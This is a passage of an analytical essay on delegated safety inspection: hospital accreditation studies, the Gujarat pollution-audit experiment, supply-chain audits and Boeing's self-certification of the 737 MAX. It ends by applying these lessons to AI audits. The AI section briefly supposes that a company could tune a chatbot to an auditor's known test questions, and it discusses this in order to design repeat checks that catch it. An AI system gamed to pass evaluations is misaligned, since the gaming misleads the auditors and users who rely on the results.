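The same calculation with the readmission gap of 0.8 points gives 24,000 fewer readmissions. Both calculations are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the two groups of hospitals cannot be compared. A defender of the estimates could reply that the bias only makes accredited hospitals look worse, so 12,000 fewer deaths is if anything too low, but would then have to explain why richer hospitals' choice to seek accreditation does not matter. Even ignoring bias, the confidence interval ranges from 3,000 to 24,000 fewer deaths.

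### Both groups were under inspection

Ashish Jha, one of Lam's co-authors, said after publication that there was little evidence that private accreditation benefited patients. The study doesn't show that inspection itself is useless, because the comparison hospitals are also inspected. State inspectors visit them without warning and apply Medicare's conditions. Lam and colleagues say that these hospitals can expect a visit every year, whereas an accreditor only has to come once every three years. Equal results could mean that both kinds of inspection work or that neither does.

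A hospital that pays for accreditation in the hope of saving more lives than a state inspection would has reason to be disappointed by this result, but a government that wants to accept private inspections in place of its own should be fairly pleased, because a good substitute would produce equal outcomes. Accreditors miss many of the serious deficiencies that state inspectors find, but there is no sign in these figures that more patients die at accredited hospitals.

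This has several possible explanations. Many of the missed deficiencies concern fire safety, which affects death rates only if there is a fire. Lam and colleagues suggest that competition, malpractice suits and pressure from insurers may keep hospitals careful whoever inspects them. Accredited hospitals may also have more money and better equipment, which could hide the harm done by weaker inspections. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is only modest evidence in favour of delegation.

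### Does it matter which accreditor a hospital picks?

Comparing accreditors with each other avoids some of these problems, because all the hospitals have chosen private inspection. Lam and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths or readmissions between the Joint Commission's 2,847 hospitals and the 490 that used a competitor. Death rates for medical conditions were 10.1 and 10.3 per cent, and readmission rates were 22.4 per cent in both groups. Overall patient ratings did not differ significantly either, although patients rated the Joint Commission's hospitals slightly lower for cleanliness.

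Kato and Zikos compared 2,764 hospitals across three accreditors on their rates of six kinds of infection and of death from six causes. After they controlled for the hospitals' characteristics, only the death rate from chronic lung disease still differed. It was about 0.2 percentage points higher at hospitals accredited by DNV than at those accredited by the Joint Commission.

*Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 946 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by DNV, all with at least 250 beds. Of 24 measures, only the death rate from heart failure differed significantly, at 11.1 per cent for the Joint Commission and 11.7 per cent for DNV. With 24 tests at the usual significance threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result. All six death rates were slightly lower at the Joint Commission's hospitals, which might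 be a sign of a small real difference. But Kayfes did not control for differences between the hospitals beyond setting a minimum size, and a well-run hospital will tend to do well on all six, so the six results are not independent.

DNV visits its hospitals every year and requires them to follow a general quality-management standard, while the Joint Commission usually visits every three years. If inspection frequency had a large effect on patients, these comparisons should have shown some sign of it, though they could easily have missed a small effect.

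### What happens when inspectors are in the building

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, avoided the selection problem by comparing each hospital with itself. At 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission inspected between 2008 and 2012, they compared Medicare patients admitted during the inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Since the inspections were unannounced, patients could not have timed their admissions to coincide with them. The two groups were also similar in age, sex and reasons for admission.

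Of patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22. The researchers then assigned random inspection dates to the hospitals 1,000 times and recalculated the change in deaths each time. The drop for the real dates was larger than 99.5 per cent of the changes for random dates, so it was probably not due to chance.

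The death rate in major teaching hospitals fell from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent, and the difference after adjustment was 0.38 percentage points. These hospitals have more staff to deploy and have traditionally prepared hard for inspections.

The inspectors' presence seems to have changed how staff behaved, but it is not clear what they did differently. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article, that infections did not fall, even though inspectors watch whether staff wash their hands, and that pressure sores did not fall either. The researchers suspect that doctors and nurses were more alert in general, and Barnett compared them to drivers who slow down when they see a police car. Death rates returned to their earlier level once the inspectors left, according to a US health agency's summary of the study by Barnett and colleagues.

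One weakness is that inspection dates may not have been entirely random. Some accreditors let hospitals choose blackout dates. If hospitals used these to avoid inspections in their worst-staffed weeks, inspection weeks would have been a little safer even if staff had not changed their behavior. A large distortion is unlikely because the numbers and types of patients were similar in inspection weeks and other weeks, but the number of nurses on duty could still have differed.

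The direct benefit was small because inspections last less than a week and happen only every few years. A drop in mortality of 0.12 percentage points among the 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks comes to about 290 deaths avoided over five years. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported that maintaining the same vigilance all year in large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths. The Joint Commission responded by urging hospitals to treat every week as if it were inspection week, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections*.

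Barnett's effect is less than a third the size of the gap in medical deaths that Lam and colleagues treated as no meaningful difference. Barnett's study had a better design for detecting a small effect. Readers who remember only that accreditation "makes no difference" and that inspection weeks "save lives" may wrongly think that Barnett found the bigger effect. Barnett's result also gives inspectors a reason to be cautious about their own findings, because hospitals perform slightly better than usual during inspections.

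### Studies that favour accreditation

Most published studies favour accreditation. Pellegrini cites a Joint Commission review of 170 articles that each included a statistical analysis, of which 135 were positive and four were negative. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 systematic review, found 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five reported no benefit, and none reported overall harm.

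Counting studies in this way is not very informative, because adding more studies with the same selection problem does not remove it. Some studies also measure how care is given instead of what happens to patients. For example, Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011), in *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures*, found that accredited hospitals did better on these process measures and had improved more since 2004. Most of these researchers worked for the Joint Commission, whose standards emphasise the same processes.

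Lewis and Hinchcliff (2023), in *Hospital accreditation*, reviewed 33 reviews. Ten of the 17 reviews on the effectiveness of care reported positive links with accreditation, but most of the reviews on safety were inconclusive. The reviews overlapped heavily, and 14 of them relied on the same randomised trial. Lewis and Hinchcliff concluded that the impact of accreditation "remains poorly understood".

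Studies from South Korea come closer to the comparison that American data cannot provide, because some Korean hospitals have no accreditation. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* (2020) covers hospitals newly accredited in 2014. Deaths from heart attack and stroke fell afterwards, with no significant change in staffing or in the kinds of patients. But treatment for both conditions may have been improving anyway, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate that from the effect of accreditation. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* (2021) reports somewhat lower heart attack mortality but no clear improvement in readmissions at accredited hospitals, which may have been better to begin with.

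Randomisation removes this doubt. In *The Hidden Health Care Crisis Behind Bars*, Alsan and Yang (2025) report what they believe is the first randomised trial of accreditation in any American medical setting. They recruited 44 small and medium-sized jails and offered half of them a generous subsidy to seek accreditation of their health care immediately. The other half got a smaller subsidy to start about two years later. The accreditor was the National Commission on Correctional Health Care, a non-profit that trains staff and inspects the jail. Its committee then decides whether to accredit the jail without knowing which jail it is.

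Only 13 of the 22 jails in the first group gained accreditation. Alsan and Yang used the random offer to estimate the effect of completing the process, because comparing just those 13 with the control group would have brought back the selection problem, since better-run jails were probably more likely to finish. They found that deaths fell by about 70 per cent in the six months after the inspection was due, mostly because fewer prisoners died in their first week. Medical records showed that staff were screening new arrivals more carefully for urgent problems such as drug withdrawal. The jails did not hire more people or make large investments.

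The size of this effect is much less certain than its direction. Deaths in small jails are rare, so a few more or fewer can change the estimate greatly. Harvey reported in *Study Shows NCCHC Accreditation Raises Healthcare Standards, Reduces Mortality, Recidivism* that an earlier version of the paper put the fall in deaths at 93 per cent. Another version, *Voluntary Accreditation and Healthcare Quality*, covers 46 jails and reports a substantial fall in deaths over 12 months. Alsan and Yang got similar results when they counted only deaths that the media had reported, so it is unlikely that accredited jails were just hiding more deaths.

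Hospitals probably have less to gain than these jails did. Few American jails have any accreditation, the sheriffs who run them often know little about medicine, and death rates in the control group were three times the official estimates. The improvement seems to have come largely from teaching staff what to do and getting guards and nurses to work together. *Can Accreditation Improve Quality?*, another version of the paper, adds that better documentation helped managers see what their staff were doing. None of this required the accreditor to be good at catching faults that a jail wanted to hide. Regulators who separate advice from inspection to keep inspectors honest may therefore lose some of this benefit, unless someone else teaches the staff.

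## The Gujarat experiment on who pays the auditor

CMS's 2026 rule left American hospitals free to choose and pay their accreditors, so evidence from hospitals cannot show what inspectors would report if someone else chose and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors measure pollution from industrial plants. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* reports a two-year trial in which a random half of the plants lost the right to choose and pay their auditors. Auditors became far more truthful, and the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. But the trial also changed how much auditors earned and whether anyone checked their work, so it does not isolate the effect of who pays.

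### How plants bought their audits

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court thought the board's inspections were failing and ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the wastewater and chimney gases, and send the results to the plant and the board. This was delegated assurance, though the board also kept its own inspectors.

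The written rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors for filing false reports and cut off water and electricity to any plant that submitted no audit report.

Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, and the board barely read them. Plants said they paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors who charged so little were probably leaving out some of the sampling and laboratory work.

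### What the reform changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. In 2009 and 2010, 233 plants came under the reformed system and 240 stayed under the old one.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the reformed group, and the plant could not refuse the assignment. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then visited unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements. These repeats are called back-checks. The colleges were not certified to audit this class of plant, so they were not competing with the auditors for work.

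In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. For each pollutant, they scored an auditor like this:

error = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant, and dividing by it puts different pollutants on one scale. Biochemical oxygen demand, for example, is a measure of how much oxygen microbes use up in a sample of wastewater. The legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre, and the standard deviation was 203 at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment elsewhere. If an auditor reported 28 and the back-check found 231, the error would be (28 − 231) ÷ 203, or −1.

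The main analysis used eight pollutants, five in wastewater (biochemical and chemical oxygen demand, dissolved solids, suspended solids and ammonia nitrogen) and three in chimney gases (sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and particulates). Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let them compare the auditors' reported readings with the colleges' repeat readings in both groups.

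### Particulates, and then everything else

Suspended particulate matter is the mixture of fine particles and droplets that leaves a chimney, and it damages the lungs and heart. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit. They reported that 73 per cent of plants were just below the limit, between 112.5 and 150 milligrams.

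The back-checks found only 19 per cent of plants in that band and 59 per cent above the limit, whereas auditors had reported 7 per cent above it. At least 52 in every 100 plants had therefore passed their audit but were over the limit when the colleges checked them.

The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, but the back-checks did not. If plants had saved money by cleaning their smoke just enough to comply, or if officials had set the limit at a level most plants already met, the back-checks would have bunched there too. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who was only understating pollution to help a client would have had no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so many auditors were probably making up compliant readings instead of measuring.

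Under the reformed system, the share of auditors' particulate readings in the narrow band fell to 39 per cent. Back-checks under the same system put 14 per cent of readings in that band, so auditors seem to have still invented some of theirs.

The pattern held across all eight pollutants. The table shows the share of readings, rather than plants, within the legal limit, calculated from the paper's regression estimates. One plant could pass on sulphur dioxide and fail on ammonia.

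| | Back-checks | Auditors' reports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

Duflo and colleagues treat the difference as the rate of false reports of compliance, which the reform cut by about 80 per cent. That rate is a net figure because readings wrongly failed offset readings wrongly passed, so the true number of false passes may be somewhat higher in both groups. The reform eliminated the excess of passes for air pollutants, but for water pollutants about 11 of the original 27 points remained.

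Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed group than at one in the old group. These firms knew how to measure pollution and did so when they had a reason to, so the reform did not work just by attracting better auditors. In DeAngelo's terms, an auditor who never takes a sample has a low probability of finding a breach, but the cause is the same commercial pressure that lowers the probability of reporting one. Training would have done little for these firms, though it did seem to help hospital accreditors with the new fire code.

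### Whether the plants polluted less

When the researchers measured pollution at the plants again, about six months after the last audit visits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. For biochemical oxygen demand, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

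The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that improved were the ones furthest above it, which faced the harshest penalties. When the board acted on a reading more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, the figure was below 10 per cent, and a plant could expect a letter instead.

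The estimated fall in pollution depends heavily on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that these readings were real, since the plants had records of violations and their other samples were also bad. That is a good reason to leave the readings uncapped, but the size of the fall remains uncertain. The researchers estimate that the reform produced benefits of $7,300 per plant at a cost of $1,300, but they call this estimate tentative.

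The reform changed auditors' incentives, so it could not affect plants that had no audit. In each of the two years, about 30 per cent of plants in the reformed group filed no audit report, much as before the trial.

### What the package hides

The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from plants no longer paying their auditors, because random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks all began together, and there were too few plants to test each one separately.

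Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, they could shop for a lenient one even if a central fund paid the fee. Back-checks would do little to deter an auditor whose reputation for leniency kept bringing in clients. Assigning auditors at random would achieve little if the fee did not cover the laboratory work. Higher pay alone would not have been enough, because an auditor could have kept the extra money. Doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. This reasoning is convincing, but the trial did not test it.

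The accuracy bonus started a year after the other reforms, which gives some evidence of its effect. Pollution readings in the reformed group's audits drifted down during the first year, as expected if plants were getting cleaner. They then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the trends in the two groups, when the bonus began. The bonus probably made auditors more honest, although anything else that changed for that group at the same time could also have caused the jump. The evidence on back-checks is weaker. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after the colleges had recently visited one of their plants, perhaps because the auditors realised that somebody might be checking.

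The experiment also lasted only two years. The colleges were new to the job, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors they check.

### More inspections by the state

A government that distrusts private auditors could send its own inspectors more often. The same four economists tested this too, in an experiment that ran alongside the audit trial and was published later. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the rate of inspection for half of a group of plants, and chose at random which plants got the extra visits. The group had 960 plants, according to the paper's *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018), and included the 473 in the audit trial. (The estimate of the audit reform's effect on emissions leaves out the plants that had extra inspections, so that the two effects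 do not mix.)

Compliance rose only slightly. The board was already targeting its inspections. Half the plants got less than one visit a year, while those it thought dirtiest might get ten. The random visits found fewer of the extreme violators, which were the plants the board was prepared to punish. Duflo and colleagues estimate, using a model fitted to the data, that an inspection chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as one chosen at random.

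This is consistent with the success of random assignment in the audit trial, because the two experiments randomised different things. The audit trial assigned auditors to plants at random, which stopped plants from choosing friendly ones. Choosing which plants to visit at random discards what the regulator knows about where the pollution is. The board did not know much, however, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. More truthful audits are one way to improve monitoring.

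### Auditors in global supply chains

Many clothing and electronics brands hire private firms to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages. In 2012, weeks after auditors had certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits. Auditors have told Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation, about requests to delete findings, or to share serious ones by email or word of mouth instead of in the report.

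Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory with each other, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

When the supplier or its agent paid for the audit, auditors recorded 8 per cent fewer violations than when the brand paid. They recorded 4 per cent fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Teams recorded about one more violation for every seven extra training courses that their most highly trained member had taken. All-male teams recorded about 5 per cent fewer violations than all-female teams and 7 per cent fewer than mixed teams. Unannounced visits produced slightly more violations than announced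 ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The 8 per cent is closer to an estimate of the effect of payment alone than anything in the Gujarat trial, and it is small compared with the change the whole Gujarat package produced. The comparison is rough because brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so even a supplier that paid had less control over the audit than a Gujarat plant did. Payment also wasn't assigned at random. Interviewees told Short and colleagues that brands did not base the decision about who paid on a supplier's record, which is reassuring but does not rule out other differences.

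A more basic weakness is that nobody went back to the factories to check the audits. The researchers counted the violations auditors recorded, and a longer list may come from a more careful team or a fussier one. A returning auditor may record fewer violations out of friendship with the managers, or because the factory has fixed what that auditor complained about last time. The analysis controls for the number of earlier audits, but not for who asked for which repairs. In Gujarat, the researchers could use the back-checks to settle such questions.

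### What an AI audit would have to share with a chimney

The Gujarat result depends mainly on a measurement that a second auditor can repeat. Two teams using the same method at the same chimney should get similar numbers, so if one auditor's numbers are always lower than the back-checker's, the auditor is doing something wrong.

Some AI tests could work this way. An auditor could put 500 medicine questions to the pharmacy chain's chatbot and count the dangerous answers under agreed marking rules, and a second auditor could repeat the test on a random sample of chatbots. A chatbot's answers to the same question may vary, but pollution also varies from day to day, and the Gujarat scores averaged many readings. The company would have to keep the tested version available, and the second auditor would need the same access as the first. New questions of the same kind would be better for the repeat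 test, in case the company had tuned the chatbot to the old ones. Gujarat's audits had a similar weakness, because plants knew when the auditors would visit and could run their filters harder on those days.

Other AI evaluations depend on judgement. Two honest experts may disagree about whether a model would give real help to someone building a weapon, or whether a company's safety argument is sound. Back-checks would still expose an auditor who had done no work, but they would not show which expert was wrong when two disagreed. A bonus for matching the back-checker could then do harm by rewarding auditors for guessing the second expert's opinion.

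Random assignment also requires auditors to be interchangeable. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, and more firms wanted the work than there were plants to assign. The few hundred specialists who can evaluate the most advanced AI systems are less interchangeable, and they may need months to learn how a company's systems work. For financial audits, where learning a client's books also takes time, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. Ordinary products such as medicine chatbots seem better suited to the Gujarat model, since many more people could learn to test them. Proposals to fund AI evaluators from a common pool would copy Gujarat's central payment, but Gujarat combined it with random assignment and back-checks.

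Finally, the auditors reported to a board that could shut a plant down. That power explains why the worst polluters cleaned up and why plants just over the limit mostly did not. If an AI company faces no penalty for a bad result, a more truthful auditor may not make its product any safer.

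## Boeing's certification of the 737 MAX by its own staff

The auditors in Gujarat worked for separate firms, but in American aviation the person who checks a new airliner on the government's behalf may be an employee of the company that builds it. Boeing employees with this authority did most of the certification work on the 737 MAX, a new version of the company's best-selling jet, which entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

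The fullest account of how this happened is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its tone is prosecutorial, but it rests largely on Boeing's emails and records and includes some of Boeing's replies. Unlike the disparity rates for hospital accreditors, those records show separately what the checkers noticed and what they reported to the government.

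### Why the government lets Boeing's employees sign

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new American airliner. The manufacturer must show that the design meets the safety rules, and the FAA must find that it does. The law lets the FAA delegate this finding to qualified people outside the agency, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years.

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, some of them manufacturers' employees, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which authorises companies instead and lets experienced ones choose whom to appoint. Boeing had about 1,500 of these "authorised representatives". Their job was to act for the FAA, but Boeing selected, paid and supervised them. Boeing managers also stood between them and the FAA's specialists, partly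 to spare the specialists too many questions.

The FAA delegates mainly because of the amount of work. Its office overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and there were more than 60 authorised representatives for every FAA engineer. Boeing's employees also know the aircraft far better than a visiting official could, and aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason.

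The inspector general of the Department of Transportation, quoted by the House committee, found that four manufacturers handled about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. Between 2010 and 2018, American airlines made more than 10 million flights a year, and only one passenger died in an accident. This safety record is weaker evidence for letting manufacturers approve most of their own work than it looks, because airline safety also depends on pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, and a design fault may take years to cause an accident.

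The FAA meant to delegate the review of familiar, low-risk designs to Boeing and to review new or critical ones itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX (32 per cent). By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87 per cent).

### How MCAS grew after its first assessment

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a new fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to update the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new aircraft. The new engines were too large to hang where the old ones had been, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. As a result, at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), engine thrust tended to push the nose even higher, and the wings could lose their lift. The control column also went slack during a test manoeuvre in which the FAA requires a smooth feel.

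Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. It did this automatically, without notifying the pilot.

The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In its hazard assessment, Boeing did not rate a false activation as dangerous enough to require a backup. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down and could do so repeatedly.

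Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the fault and correct it. FAA guidance allows four seconds for such a reaction. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic".

In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far as before. The House committee found that Boeing did not then re-evaluate the system or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed. The chief project engineer, who approved the change, told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had been slow to react to it.

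Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, for a military tanker. The tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the controls.

### What the FAA heard

Boeing did not hide the existence of MCAS from the FAA, and some of its documents called the system new. But the FAA did not receive the information that would have made MCAS look dangerous, as the committee's records show:

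| Date | Inside Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot takes over ten seconds to react to MCAS in a simulator. At least four authorised representatives later know of this | Nothing, as far as the committee could find |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS externally as an addition to an older system called Speed Trim. An authorised representative agrees | Early briefings that present MCAS as a change to Speed Trim |
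| December 2015 | An authorised representative asks whether the failure of one sensor could make MCAS misbehave | Nothing about this concern |
| 30 March 2016 | Managers approve the more powerful MCAS | A request, the same morning, to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agrees does not know about the redesign |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, an authorised representative raises concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation. Colleagues dismiss them | Nothing about these concerns |

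According to the minutes of the June 2013 meeting, Boeing chose the Speed Trim description because "there may be a greater certification and training impact" if it emphasised that MCAS was new. Training mattered because Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA made pilots train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had an option on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million.

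Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA "on numerous occasions" that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. An international panel of regulators commissioned by the FAA to review the certification found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans and some of its safety documents to describe the change. Both accounts can be true, because the panel also found that separate groups within the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments. An official could therefore have watched the new version fly without knowing how it worked or what the safety analysis had assumed.

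The FAA also let Boeing approve two safety analyses relevant to MCAS. In 2015 the agency had decided to retain approval of the stabiliser analysis, which covered MCAS. In December 2016, nine months after the redesign, it accepted Boeing's analysis and delegated the approval to Boeing. A month later it rejected the other analysis because some information needed correcting, but it let Boeing approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

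In DeAngelo's terms, the chance of finding the fault was fairly high and the chance of reporting it was very low. The high chance of finding it supports the usual argument for self-assessment, that insiders know where a system is weak. An authorised representative asked about the single sensor almost three years before the first crash, when nobody at the FAA was asking about it. But the question did not establish that there was a fault. When a representative's adviser raised the subject of bad sensor data in 2016, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Boeing could have discovered the error by repeating its failure analysis for the new version of MCAS.

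The representatives who stayed silent may not have broken any rule. Boeing said it had no duty to share the simulator result, and the committee accepts that staying silent did not violate FAA regulations or guidance in some of the cases it criticises. The representatives' formal task was to decide whether the design met written requirements. A regulator that also expects delegates to report their doubts has to make that part of their job.

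### Two crashes

A mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air MAX in October 2018. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention cutting the power.

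A different crew flew the same aircraft the next day, 29 October. MCAS activated more than 20 times while they tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had removed MCAS from the manual, so the pilots had no reason to suspect it. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed just after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

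Poor maintenance also contributed to the Indonesian crash, and the FAA later revoked the repair certificate of the Florida company that had rebuilt the sensor. But sensors on the outside of an aircraft often break, because birds and airport equipment hit them. The Indonesian investigators, whose report the House committee quotes, concluded that relying on one sensor had made the flight controls vulnerable to the failure of that sensor.

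The MAX had an alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. In August 2017, Boeing discovered that more than 80 per cent of the fleet lacked a working alert. An authorised representative consented to a plan to postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but it was part of the approved design, so every aircraft delivered without a working one did not match that design. Checking whether an aircraft matches its approved design is much simpler than judging a new flight-control system, but here too the representative did not inform the FAA.

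### Pressure on the people who signed

Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in November 2016, at the height of their work on the MAX, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of those who responded, 39 per cent said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29 per cent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The second figure may be more serious, because the FAA can do little about unreported pressure.

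In most of the cases the committee documents, representatives kept quiet or went along with a company plan. The survey does not show that anyone approved a design they believed to be unsafe. One would expect this pattern from mild pressure, because an engineer who would refuse to sign a false statement may still decide not to call the FAA about a doubt that colleagues have already dismissed.

The FAA had some warning. In a settlement that took effect in 2016, Boeing paid $12 million over quality and compliance failures and agreed that the two most senior people in its authorised unit would not advocate for the company. The FAA opened a formal case about pressure on the representatives in November 2018 and sent further letters of investigation in 2019 and 2020.

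In a survey that ended in February 2020, 43 per cent of respondents from the FAA's own safety organisation said the agency delegated too much. Among respondents in its aircraft certification branch, 56 per cent thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff responded, and people with complaints may have been more likely to do so. However, 69 per cent of respondents said they were comfortable reporting safety concerns.

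The committee also describes two disputes, over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection, in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing. If the committee's account is right, the FAA was also subject to capture, and moving work from Boeing's staff to the FAA's would not have been enough to remove it.

### Whether the FAA would have done better

Defenders of delegation can point out that government engineers also missed the problem. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reported the inspector general's conclusion that the FAA had failed to spot the flaws in MCAS during certification in 2015 and 2016. For most of that time, the FAA had kept the review of the relevant safety analyses for itself instead of delegating it to Boeing. Similarly, after the 787's batteries caught fire in 2013, accident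 investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment was incomplete and that the FAA had reviewed it without noticing.

But the FAA's engineers had only partial information about MCAS. The international panel believed that if the engineers had known the details, they would probably have required an "issue paper", a document that sets out a difficult question for closer study. The FAA produced 88 issue papers for the MAX, none of them on MCAS. The panel thought one would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main means of raising the nose. The panel had the benefit of hindsight, but its judgement is plausible because the danger was easy to see once someone considered the sensor, the stabiliser and the pilot together.

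To catch the problem with MCAS, the FAA needed only to examine the few new systems that could cause a crash, as it had said it would. Defenders are also right that the FAA could not have certified the whole aircraft itself, because it would have needed to hire hundreds of specialists, many of them from Boeing.

To review the high-risk systems itself, the FAA had to know which ones they were, and it depended on Boeing to tell it. A company that wants less scrutiny has a reason to describe a new system as a small change to an old one. A government that delegates low-risk work therefore has to judge the risk itself, or at least check the maker's classification, before deciding who will do the assessment.

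The inspector general's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, examined how the certification went wrong. According to AVweb, an aviation news site, the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but the FAA still had a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. One cause was that the FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in existing aircraft models.

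The process was even worse at handling a system that changed during certification. Boeing settled on its description of MCAS in 2013, when the software could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. That description still influenced how closely the FAA examined MCAS after Boeing had raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. An assessment covers only the version the assessor examined, so a large change should reopen both the assessment and the decision to delegate it. The same problem affects AI developers' risk reports, because models change more often than aircraft do.

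### The reforms, and the return of Boeing's authority

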